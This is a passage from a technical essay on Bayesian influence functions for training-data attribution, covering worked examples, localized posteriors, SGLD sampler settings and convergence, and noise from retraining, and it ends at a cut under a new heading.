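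Agreement was weaker for a more complicated model of animal abundance, perhaps because the posterior draws were less accurate. With real data on Swiss tits from 263 sites, the package produced 5,000 approximate bootstrap results in about 60 seconds, whereas refitting the model would have taken an estimated 250 days. The sites that most influenced the national population estimate were not the ones that most influenced the total for the surveyed sites, so an observation's influence depends on the observable.

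These tests are good evidence that the identity works in practice, since they used real refits and misspecified models. But the models were small enough to sample well. A neural network has far more parameters and a degenerate posterior, and the rest of the argument depends on how the covariance behaves in that setting.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the measurements 1, 2 and 6, the model has one parameter $w$, and the loss on a measurement $x$ is $\tfrac12(w - x)^2$. Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with mean $w$ and variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 3 and variance $\tfrac13$. The query is a new measurement, 5, and the training example of interest is the 6.

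The trained weight is 3 and the Hessian is also 3. The gradient is $3 - 5 = -2$ for the query and $3 - 6 = -3$ for the example, so the classical influence is

$$-(-2)\cdot\tfrac13\cdot(-3) = -2$$

For the Bayesian score, let $\Delta = w - 3$. Apart from constants, which don't affect a covariance, the query's loss is $\tfrac12\Delta^2 - 2\Delta$ and the example's loss is $\tfrac12\Delta^2 - 3\Delta$. The linear parts have covariance $6\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = 2$. The quadratic parts have covariance $\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(\Delta^2) = \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac29 = \tfrac1{18}$. The linear and quadratic parts don't covary with each other because the posterior is symmetric. The Bayesian influence is therefore

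$$-\left(2 + \tfrac1{18}\right) \approx -2.056$$

The extra $\tfrac1{18}$ arises because the average loss on the query depends on how widely the copies spread around the posterior mean, as well as on how far that mean is from 5. Giving the 6 more weight moves the mean towards 5, which accounts for the −2. It also adds data and so narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss a little more.

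Plummer's formula for normal models contains the same term. With unit variance, an observation with residual $r$ and leverage $h$ (the rate at which the fitted value changes with the observation) has an influence of size $r^2h + \tfrac12h^2$ on its own loss. The measurement 6 has $r = 3$ and $h = \tfrac13$, so the second term is $\tfrac1{18}$.

The difference is clearer for an example that the model already fits perfectly. If the data were 1, 3 and 5, the posterior would be the same, but the middle measurement would have a gradient of zero. Its classical influence on every query would therefore be zero, while its Bayesian influence on the loss at 5 would be $-\tfrac1{18}$, entirely because the measurement narrows the posterior. Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose. The measurement makes the posterior more certain, but a small change in its weight would not move a model trained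 to the minimum.

Both scores are rates of change, and neither predicts the effect of deleting the 6 very well. Deletion raises the average query loss by 4.21, about twice the 2.06 that the Bayesian score suggests. The next term of the approximation is available from the same posterior draws. Iba gives the formula, which in terms of losses is

$$\frac{\partial^2\, \mathbb{E}_a[\phi]}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_k} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi - \bar\phi)(\ell_i - \bar\ell_i)(\ell_k - \bar\ell_k)\big]$$

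where bars denote posterior averages. Including it raises the prediction for deleting the 6 to 3.24. When $i$ and $k$ are different examples, the formula measures how they interact, for instance because they are near-copies. The ordinary score omits such interactions, since the covariance with a sum of losses is just the sum of the separate covariances.

### The general expansion

The same calculation works for any model whose posterior is close to a normal distribution around $w^*$ with covariance matrix $H^{-1}$. Let $g_\phi$ and $g_i$ be the gradients of the observable and the example's loss at $w^*$, and let $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ be their Hessians. Kreer and colleagues expand both functions around $w^*$ and take the covariance term by term:

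$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_i) \;\approx\; -\,g_\phi^\top H^{-1} g_i \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H_\phi H^{-1} H_i H^{-1}\right) \;-\; \dots$$

The first term is the classical influence function. The second compares how the two functions curve, and it equals $-\tfrac1{18}$ in the worked example. The Hessian of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, $n$, so the first term shrinks like $1/n$ and the second like $1/n^2$. With enough data, the Bayesian score therefore approaches the classical one wherever the classical one is valid. Iba derives the same limit for his matrix.

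The argument assumes a fixed number of weights, because the trace adds up contributions from every direction. Suppose each measurement in the worked example had 36 coordinates instead of one, and the data and the query differed only in the first. The classical score would still be −2, but the trace term would also be −2. So in a large network, a large dataset alone doesn't make the trace term negligible.

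The expansion also omits a term found in Giordano and Broderick's more careful analysis of posterior averages. This term contains the third derivative of the loss, which measures how lopsided the posterior is. A normal approximation drops the term because it is symmetric, although the term is of the same order as the trace term.

A model of waiting times shows that it can matter. The data are waits of 1, 2 and 3 minutes, $\theta$ is the arrival rate, and the loss on a wait $x$ is $\theta x - \log\theta$. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the Bayesian influence of the 3-minute wait on $\theta$ is −0.167, twice the classical value of −0.083. The observable is $\theta$ itself, which has no curvature, so the trace term is zero. The whole difference therefore comes from the posterior's longer tail towards high rates.

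Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation fails for neural networks. They use the expansion only to show that the covariance generalises the classical formula, and they calculate the covariance from sampled losses.

### Holding the posterior near one model

The full posterior of a neural network is impractical to start from. It covers every set of weights that fits the data, including many networks that barely resemble the one being studied, and nobody can sample it reliably. It also may not exist. In the model that predicts $u + v$, all points on an infinitely long line fit equally well, so with a flat prior the total probability is infinite.

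Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a penalty on the distance from the trained weights:

$$p_\gamma(w) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\sum_j \ell_j(w) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

This is the localized posterior, and $\gamma$ is the localization strength. The local Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance under this distribution. The derivation of the identity carries over unchanged, with the penalty acting as the prior. This prior is unusual because its centre comes from training on the same data, and that centre stays fixed when an example's factor changes.

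*The Loss Kernel* (2025), which also uses covariances of losses to study networks, describes the local score as "well-defined even for singular models". A language model's losses are never negative, so the loss term in the exponent can only reduce the density, and the penalty alone makes the total probability finite. The covariances are also finite if the losses grow no faster than some power of the weights. The trained weights don't have to be at a minimum, so the definition also applies to a model partway through training.

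**Weak localization.** If $w^*$ is a minimum and the losses are close to quadratic around it, the exponent is approximately $-\tfrac12\Delta^\top(H + \gamma I)\Delta$, with $\Delta = w - w^*$. The posterior is then nearly normal with covariance matrix $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, and the leading term of the score is

$$-\,g_\phi^\top (H + \gamma I)^{-1} g_i$$

This is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. In flat directions only the penalty holds the copies near $w^*$.

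In practice, a second setting, the inverse temperature $\beta$, multiplies the training loss in the exponent. The leading term then becomes $-g_\phi^\top(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}g_i$, which equals $1/\beta$ times the damped influence function with damping $\gamma/\beta$. The factor $1/\beta$ is the same for all examples, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Raising $\gamma$ or lowering $\beta$ does affect the ranking, because either change increases the damping. Kreer and colleagues justify $\beta$ partly by arguing that the dataset's size needn't match the effective amount of data in ordinary training.

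**Strong localization.** If $\gamma$ is much larger than every curvature of the total loss, the penalty alone determines the shape of the posterior. The copies lie in a small ball around $w^*$, with variance $1/\gamma$ in every direction, and within that ball the losses are almost linear. The score approaches

$$-\,\frac{g_\phi^\top g_i}{\gamma}$$

which is gradient similarity divided by $\gamma$, with the sign reversed. The trace term shrinks like $1/\gamma^2$ and disappears faster.

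The choice of $\gamma$ can therefore change which example ranks first. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1 and a query gradient of $(1, 1)$, the leading terms are as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Example with gradient (10, 0) | Example with gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −1.000 |
| 1 | −0.099 | −0.500 |
| 10 | −0.091 | −0.091 |
| 100 | −0.050 | −0.010 |
| 1,000 | −0.009 | −0.001 |

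The second example helps the query more when $\gamma$ is below 10, and the first helps more when it is above 10. A very large $\gamma$ would make sampling unnecessary, since gradient similarity can be computed from a single model.

### Two kinds of flat direction

Kreer and colleagues write that their approach "naturally handles the degenerate loss landscapes" of neural networks. The leading term of the score is the damped influence function, so it isn't obvious that the covariance improves on damping at a degenerate minimum. The answer differs between two small models with zero curvature at the minimum.

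Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and two training examples with losses $w^4 + w$ and $w^4 - w$, and the observable is $w$ itself. The total loss, $2w^4$, has its minimum at $w = 0$, where the curvature is zero even though the loss rises on both sides. The first example has a gradient of 1 there, so its influence on $w$ with damping $\gamma$ is $-1/\gamma$, which grows without limit in magnitude as $\gamma$ shrinks.

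The covariance behaves differently. The localized posterior is proportional to $\exp(-2w^4 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}w^2)$. It is symmetric, so $w^4$ and $w$ don't covary, and the score is simply minus the variance of $w$. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the quartic loss still confines the copies, and the score has a finite limit:

$$-\frac{\int w^2 e^{-2w^4}\,dw}{\int e^{-2w^4}\,dw} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\frac{\Gamma(3/4)}{\Gamma(1/4)} \approx -0.239$$

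Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| $\gamma$ | Damped influence | Local Bayesian influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | −0.084 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.208 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −0.236 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −0.239 |

The divergence of the damped score reflects how the minimum actually behaves. If the first example's factor rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to about $-\tfrac12\epsilon^{1/3}$, a function whose slope at $\epsilon = 0$ is infinite. That slope is useless for predicting the effect of a larger change. Deleting the example moves the minimum from 0 to 0.63, but the damped score with $\gamma = 0.01$ predicts a move to 100. Without localization, deletion moves the posterior average from 0 to 0.32, and the covariance predicts 0.24.

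The shape of the loss also affects how quickly influence declines as data accumulate. If each of $n$ examples adds $w^2/2$ to the loss, the variance of $w$ is $1/n$. If each adds $w^4$ instead, the variance is $0.338/\sqrt n$. For a million examples, the variances are 0.000001 and 0.000338. Even in a very large dataset, a single example can therefore have far more influence along a direction where the loss is flat near its minimum. The covariance includes this effect without anyone having to identify the direction or its power law.

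Suppose the total loss is exactly constant along some direction $v$, but the losses of individual examples are not. In the simplest case, the losses of two examples contain $+v$ and $-v$, which cancel in the total. Let the observable be $v$. The damped influence of the first example is $-1/\gamma$, as before. In the localized posterior, only the penalty limits $v$, so $v$ is normally distributed with variance $1/\gamma$, and the Bayesian influence is also $-1/\gamma$. The two scores are identical, and the data contribute nothing to their size.

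The earlier model that predicts $u + v$ behaves the same way when we add the example that depends on $u$ alone. The localized posterior before the addition is exactly normal and the observable is linear, so the covariance reproduces the damped influences on $u$, which are 17.7 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 175.2 for $\gamma = 0.01$. Sampling would give these values with some noise.

Replacing the penalty with a genuine prior doesn't remove the problem. If the prior gives $v$ a variance of $s^2$, the score for the two cancelling examples becomes $-s^2$, so it depends on the width of the prior instead of $\gamma$.

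This second case doesn't arise if every example's loss is at its own minimum along the flat set, because each loss is then constant along the set. The network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ has a trench of this kind, since all points with $w_1w_2 = 1$ make the same predictions. So does the $u + v$ model before the new example is added, because all four original measurements depend only on the sum. There, the influence of the 6 on the sum approaches 0.75 as $\gamma$ shrinks, as it should. Redundancies that leave the network's predictions unchanged are therefore fairly harmless, and so are flat sets on which a network fits every training example perfectly. Problems arise when moving along the flat set lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others by the same total amount.

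Exact cancellation over a long distance must be rare in a trained network, but approximate cancellation over a limited distance can also matter. Along a flat direction, the penalty lets the copies spread roughly $1/\sqrt\gamma$ from the centre. Suppose the total loss has a level floor from $v = -1$ to $v = 1$ with steep walls on either side. With $\gamma = 100$, the copies stay within a few tenths of the centre and rarely reach the walls, so the score for the two cancelling examples is about −0.01, which matches the damped score. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the copies spread evenly across the floor and the score approaches $-\tfrac13$, while the damped score diverges.

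The covariance fixes the Hessian's failure in directions where the loss does rise, provided that $\gamma$ is small enough for the copies to reach the rise. In directions where the loss stays level over that distance, the covariance amounts to damping. The claim that the local score exists at degenerate minima is true in both cases, but the damped Gauss–Newton score also exists there, so existence is a weak requirement.

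The penalty also depends on how the network expresses its function. If a program stores the weight $v$ as $v' = 10v$, the same penalty on $v'$ constrains $v$ a hundred times more strongly, and the score in the second case changes from $-1/\gamma$ to $-1/(100\gamma)$. In networks with rectified linear units (which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero), multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction the same. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have different local scores, as they can with ordinary damping.

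Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are part of the definition of the posterior and that there is no rigorous way to choose them, which they list as a limitation of the method in their ICLR slides. More computation can't settle the choice, because additional draws only make the covariance estimate more precise for the chosen settings. This is true of any sampling method, including stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of gradient descent that Kreer and colleagues use.

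They suggest using strong and weak penalties to study influence at different scales. A strong penalty shows which examples matter for tiny adjustments to the model, while a weak one brings in more distant features of the loss landscape. This is reasonable if an investigator reports scores over a range of settings. But if an example ranks first at one value of $\gamma$ and not at another, the ranking depends partly on the penalty, which is a concern for anyone who needs a single ranking.

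## Drawing the samples

The localized posterior of a large network has one dimension per weight, and no formula produces draws from it directly. Kreer and colleagues approximate these draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Like ordinary training, SGLD takes small steps down the gradient of the loss on random batches of data, but it also adds random noise to every weight at every step. The noise keeps the weights from settling where the loss is low. In the long run, they should visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

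### The algorithm

A *chain* is a sequence of altered copies of the model, each one step away from the last. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Start a chain at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Calculate the current copy's loss on every training example under study and on every query, and store the results.
3. Pick a random batch of $m$ training examples and take one SGLD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chain has $T$ copies.
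5. Return to $w^*$ and start another chain with new random numbers, until there are $C$ chains.
6. Pool all the copies and calculate the covariance between each training example's losses and each query's losses.

The SGLD step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\gamma\,(w_t - w^*) + n\beta\,\hat g_t\Big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\xi_t$ contains an independent standard normal draw for each weight, and $\hat g_t$ is the loss gradient averaged over the $m$ examples in the batch. Multiplying $\hat g_t$ by $n$ estimates the gradient of the whole training loss, which $\beta$ scales. The term with $\gamma$ comes from the penalty and pulls the weights towards their trained values.

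The stored losses form two matrices with one column per copy, $L$ for the training examples and $\Phi$ for the queries. After subtracting each row's mean, the complete table of scores from $N = CT$ copies is

$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\,(L - \bar L)(\Phi - \bar\Phi)^\top$$

The last line of the published algorithm omits the minus sign, so implementing it as written gives the covariance, which is positive when an example helps. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuned language models, reports the correlation without the minus sign for this reason.

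Only step 3 needs gradients. Step 2 just runs the model on each text being studied. These texts can be a small selection and don't have to be in the batch, but the batches must represent the training data because they determine the posterior. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 sequences against 18 queries in their timing experiments.

### What the settings do

**Step size.** In the SGLD update, half the step size multiplies the pull of the gradient and the penalty, and the whole step size is the variance of the noise. With this ratio, the copies approach the right distribution as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but at any finite step size they spread slightly too widely. If the exponent of the posterior has curvature $\kappa$ in some direction, the variance settles at

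$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - \epsilon\kappa/4}$$

instead of $1/\kappa$. The chain diverges once $\epsilon\kappa$ reaches 4.

In the one-weight model with the measurements 1, 2 and 6, $\kappa$ is 3. A step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.360 instead of 0.333, so the influence of the 6 on the query comes out at −2.23 instead of −2.06. A step size of 0.01 gives an influence of −2.07, but the chain then takes about 67 steps, instead of 7, to reach a position that depends little on where it started.

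The random batches also add noise. With step size $\epsilon$, the variance of this noise per step is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, while the variance of the noise that SGLD adds deliberately is proportional to $\epsilon$. A small enough step size therefore makes the batch noise negligible by comparison, so SGLD can work without the full gradient.

**Inverse temperature.** Kreer and colleagues tune the product $n\beta$ as a single number, which acts as an effective dataset size. The average training loss rises above its minimum by about $1/(2n\beta)$ for each direction in which the loss confines the copies more than the penalty does, whatever the curvature. Raising the loss by 1 takes about 4,000 such directions when $n\beta = 2{,}000$, but only 60 when $n\beta = 30$. With a low $n\beta$, the sampled copies can therefore predict much worse than the trained model.

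With localization strength $\gamma$, the copies' standard deviation in a flat direction is $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which is 0.058 for $\gamma = 300$ and 0.01 for $\gamma = 10{,}000$. The penalty and the loss have equal effect in directions where the average loss per example has curvature $\gamma/(n\beta)$. In directions with lower curvature, the penalty dominates, and the score moves towards gradient similarity.

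**Burn-in** means discarding the first $b$ copies in a chain, so that the scores come from the period after the losses have climbed. A chain starts at the trained weights, where the loss is lower than at a typical draw, and the losses rise as the noise spreads the copies out. All the examples share this rise, which can make otherwise unrelated losses correlate. For example, if two unrelated losses each climb steadily by three times the standard deviation of their random fluctuations, their correlation over the chain will be about 0.43.

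Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every weight, so the most strongly curved direction limits the step size for all of them. If two directions have curvatures of 10,000 and 1, a step size of 0.00001 keeps the error small in the first, but the sampler then needs about 200,000 steps to settle in the second. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. RMSProp, a method from ordinary training, does this by dividing each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. The sampler scales the variance of the noise by the same factor, so the target distribution stays the same, apart from a small error because the factor changes during the run. If we ignore batch noise, preconditioning reduces the 200,000 steps to about 2,000.

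Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned SGLD gives better results over a wider range of settings. But its step sizes aren't comparable with those of plain SGLD. For example, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the preconditioned sampler on a small network with a step size of 0.001 and $\gamma = 5{,}000$. With the same values in plain SGLD, the penalty would multiply any displacement by −1.5 at every step, and the chain would diverge.

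In most of their language experiments, Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights and kept the rest at their trained values. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, while multilayer-perceptron layers process each position separately. This restriction leaves fewer dimensions to sample, but the score then omits any influence an example has through the fixed weights. For EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues instead included only the multilayer-perceptron layers, so the two methods can give different results on the same model simply because they cover different parts of it. Kreer and colleagues sampled both kinds of layer for the timing experiments and some additional examples.

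### The published settings

The experiments used two image classifiers, Inception-v1 and the much smaller ResNet-9, and models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The last column of the table follows from Kreer and colleagues' update rule without preconditioning, but they do not give it themselves.

| Experiment | Batch | Chains × draws | Burn-in | Step size | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Steps for the penalty to bind |
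|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision: Inception-v1 | 256 | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Language: Pythia-2.8B | 64 | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 0.0000008 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 357 |
| Scaling: Pythia models of several sizes | 32 | 4 × 500 | 0 | 0.000005 | 30 | 300 | 1,333 |
| Retraining: ResNet-9 | 1,024 | 4 × 100 | 0 | 0.00001 | 200 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Retraining: Pythia-14M | 128 | 4 × 300 | 150 | 0.000002 | 800 | 50,000 | 20 |

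The penalty is 167 times as strong in the last row as in the scaling runs. The loss and penalty balance at a curvature of 3.5 in the language runs, 50 for ResNet-9 and 100 for Inception-v1. So in the image experiments, the penalty shapes the posterior in all but the most strongly curved directions.

To see where the last column comes from, suppose the loss is flat. The penalty then multiplies the displacement from $w^*$ by $1 - \epsilon\gamma/2$ at each step, so it has little effect until about $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps have passed. That is about 20 steps in the retraining runs, whose chains have at least 100, but over 1,300 in the scaling runs, whose chains stop after 500. After 500 steps, the variance in a flat direction has reached only about 53% of its final value. The loss can confine the weights sooner, but it does so within 500 steps only in directions where the average loss has a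 curvature above about 17.

The scaling chains therefore end while the copies are still spreading out, and they have no burn-in. They were run mainly to measure computing time. Convergence doesn't affect the time per draw, but a chain long enough to settle would take several times as long in total.

### Random error in the scores

Even a perfect sampler gives a noisy covariance estimate, because the number of draws is finite. For two unrelated losses, the correlation calculated from $N$ independent draws has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.03 with 1,000 draws. That is small for a single pair, but an investigator usually looks at the training examples with the highest correlations. Among a million examples unrelated to the query, the highest correlation would be about 0.15 by chance.

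Successive copies in a chain aren't independent, so the real error is larger. If the 400 draws in the ResNet-9 runs were independent, the error would be 0.05. But in directions where only the penalty confines the copies, each displacement is 95% of the previous one plus noise. For losses that vary along such directions, 400 draws give only as much information as about 20 independent ones, and the error is 0.22. The copies change faster where the loss curves strongly, so the real error is between 0.05 and 0.22. These estimates, like the 0.03, follow from standard statistics for the plain update and are not in the paper. The scores from those runs still predicted retraining about as well as EK-FAC did, so they contain real information, but a single score near zero means little.

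Longer chains, more chains and wider spacing between the recorded copies all reduce this error. Spacing saves computation because evaluating every example (step 2) often takes the most compute, and successive copies give nearly the same losses.

### Whether the chains converge

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses the same sampler to detect abnormal inputs, describes the covariance of the recorded losses as an unbiased estimator of the Bayesian influence. That is true for independent draws from the posterior. SGLD only approximates such draws, and there is no proof that the approximation holds for degenerate minima.

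The existing proofs of convergence assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. With $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so even with two layers the gradient grows like the cube of the distance. They also cite an older theorem that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

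The earlier one-weight model with total loss $2w^4$ shows why this needn't matter in practice. With a step size of 0.01 and no penalty, the gradient step lands farther from zero whenever $|w|$ exceeds about 7.1, and the chain then diverges. But the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.49. Noise would eventually push an endless chain past 7.1, but no chain of realistic length will get there. Nobody knows how large the safe region is for real networks, which Hitchcock and Hoogland regard as a central open problem.

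They had no proof, so they tested samplers on a quantity whose true value is known, the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how degenerate a minimum is. Near the minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\delta$ of the lowest value shrinks like $\delta^\lambda$ as $\delta$ goes to zero, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. It equals half the number of weights if the loss curves upward in every direction, and it is smaller if some directions are flat.

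The usual estimate of $\lambda$ is $n\beta$ times the amount by which the average loss of the sampled copies exceeds the loss at the trained weights. Mathematicians have worked out the true value for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated such networks with up to about 100 million weights, placed them exactly at minima of known degeneracy, and compared five samplers.

Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only in a narrow range, where many of its chains diverged. The two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, one based on RMSProp and the other on Adam, were accurate over a wider range and had less random error. They also ranked networks by degeneracy more reliably. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its estimates become absurdly large when the step size is too high, so the user can tell that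 something is wrong. Adam's errors grow gradually, without an obvious sign in the losses.

They also estimated the coefficient for single attention heads in a small language model. The true value is unknown in that setting, so they could compare the methods only on stability. RMSProp gave consistent results from one training checkpoint to the next, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values with no warning.

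Adapting the step size doesn't remove every error. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate minima, while the two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at less degenerate ones. In a real network, nobody knows in advance how degenerate the minimum is.

This evidence is encouraging for Bayesian influence but indirect, because the learning coefficient depends on the average loss of the copies, whereas an influence score depends on how the losses on two particular examples vary together. A sampler could estimate the average correctly and still get the covariances wrong. The benchmark is still a good reason to use RMSProp, and a reason to be cautious about any score that comes from a single step size.

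### How far the copies move

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, raised a more basic difficulty by asking whether the copies in a chain still behave like the model under study, Pythia-1B. Using the task of closing nested brackets, they counted a copy as preserving the predictions if its accuracy had changed by at most 0.02, its loss by at most 0.1, and its predicted probabilities hardly at all. They also required that no weight matrix had moved by more than half the root-mean-square of its entries.

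They ran plain SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four points in training, with two chains for each combination. With the standard settings of a widely used software library ($\gamma = 100$, a step size of 0.00001 and 160 steps), the weights moved by about three times their typical size. With a step size of 0.0001, they moved by about seven times. None of the 48 chains ended at weights that preserve the model's predictions.

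The noise caused nearly all of this movement. At each step it was hundreds of times larger than the movement from the loss gradient, so the distance depended on the step size and the number of steps and was the same at both inverse temperatures. At the smaller step size, the gradient still trained the full model on the bracket strings. The sampled copies therefore had a lower loss than the original, and most of the estimated learning coefficients were negative, although a true learning coefficient never is.

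A stronger penalty keeps the copies close to the trained weights. With $\gamma$ at one million, all 48 chains stayed where the predictions are preserved, but the penalty was so strong that the loss had a negligible effect and the copies were just random perturbations of those weights. Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning the chain can't solve the problem. They instead drew small random perturbations, kept only those that preserve the predictions, and weighted them by their loss.

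They tested the estimator of the learning coefficient, not the Bayesian influence function, and used different settings from Kreer and colleagues. The negative estimates come from subtracting the loss at the trained weights. They don't carry over to the Bayesian influence function, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance.

The distance calculation carries over because it depends only on the sampler. Measurements by Ji and colleagues imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a size between about 0.013 and 0.024. If other Pythia models are similar, the published language settings, with $\gamma = 7{,}000$, let each weight in a flat direction vary by roughly 50% to 90% of its typical size. In the scaling runs, the weights would move by about two to three times their typical size within 500 steps. Both amounts are at or above the limit of one half. Preconditioning would not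 help, because it makes the copies reach their final spread sooner, and in the scaling runs that spread is even wider.

It is less clear how much this matters for influence scores. The covariance identity holds for any posterior, including one whose copies predict badly. Kreer and colleagues treat $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as ways to choose the scale at which to study influence, and on that view a wide posterior is legitimate. But an investigator who asks why a chatbot refuses a question wants to know about that chatbot. If most copies no longer produce fluent text, the covariance mainly describes which losses rise together as the network breaks down. Losses on similar texts might well rise together, so the scores could look sensible without showing how the training data affected the chatbot.

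Ji and colleagues found that, where the predictions are preserved, the change in the model's predictions was almost exactly quadratic in the size of the perturbation, to within 0.04% at a perturbation of 2.5% of typical weight size. If individual losses behave similarly, a covariance over copies this close to the original would add little to what gradients and Hessians already give. The main theoretical advantage of sampling over damping comes from regions where the quadratic approximation fails, and in Pythia-1B those may be mostly regions where the predictions are no longer preserved.

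### What better sampling can fix

Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is the method's main weakness, but argue that sampling errors can be reduced, unlike the structural errors of EK-FAC. Better samplers, convergence checks and settings would improve the scores without changing the method. They therefore expect better results on language models, where the scores depended heavily on the settings even after a wide search.

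The argument is sound for random error, bias from a finite step size, and chains that are too short. Several samplers from 2026 address these problems, although none of their published tests involve influence scores. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) replaces SGLD's update with a random walk on a grid, in which batch noise doesn't affect the variance of each weight's step. In regression and classification tests, this sampler remained stable in cases where SGLD failed, including when a few batches had extreme gradients.

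Other work concerns the preconditioner. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) uses curvature information from the optimizer that trains the network to speed up movement in weakly curved directions. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) recommends learning the preconditioner during burn-in and then fixing it, which removes the error caused by changing it during the run. The inverse Hessian was the best preconditioner in its example, but may not help when the Hessian is poorly conditioned, as at a degenerate minimum. The Hessian therefore remains a practical obstacle for the sampler, even though the definition of influence no longer includes it.

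Better sampling doesn't settle how far the copies should move from the trained model, which depends on the choice of $\gamma$. In the test by Ji and colleagues, which used $\gamma = 100$, the noise had moved each weight by about 0.04 when the chains stopped. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 in flat directions, so a perfect sampler with the same settings would move the copies even farther.

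## Other attribution methods that average over many models

SGLD makes its copies by adding noise to one trained model, but repeated training on the same data also produces different models. If someone deletes an example and retrains, part of the change in the query's loss comes from the deletion and part from the new starting weights and data order. The effect of an example is therefore the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without it.

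Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, illustrate this with two suspect training examples. Deleting the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while deleting the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should probably delete the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

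### How large the noise is

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared this noise with the effects that attribution methods try to estimate. They used 150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 small photographs, so that they could delete every training image in turn. They trained a small network ten times with and without each image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then used a t-test to compare the average change in loss on each test image with the variation among the models. By the usual convention, a p-value above 0.05 means the test can't distinguish the effect from noise.

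When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When only the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so these values are rough, but most of the effects were clearly small compared with the noise. A few pairs of training and test images had a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs. Finding these pairs requires the repeated training that attribution methods are supposed to avoid.

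In the main digit experiment, none of the gradient methods gave average scores that correlated with the average effect of deletion. The scores did correlate with the effect of one extra training step on the example, a much more local change. One method, the cosine of the angle between two gradients, gave nearly the same scores in every run (p = 0.003), although the effect of deletion varied widely. A stable score can therefore be wrong, including a Bayesian influence score that barely changes from one chain to the next.

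Too few runs can also produce low correlations. Suppose that deleting an example changes the query's loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. For the measured effect to be twice its standard error, an experimenter needs about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw this problem in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of deleting single examples was near zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs. Their predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run, so the result doesn't show that the methods in the 2023 experiments would also have done well with more runs.

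Panda and colleagues account for the noise in their definition of influence, which measures how easily a statistical test could detect, from the query's loss, whether a model's training data included a given set of examples. A score of $\mu$ means that detecting this is as hard as distinguishing a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, when both have a standard deviation of 1. The example above would score about 0.1 in absolute value. To avoid retraining, they compare the query's gradient with the gradients of random batches, some with the examples and some without, during a single run. However, a single run has only one set of starting weights, and in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, starting weights caused more variation than batches did.

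### Distributional attribution

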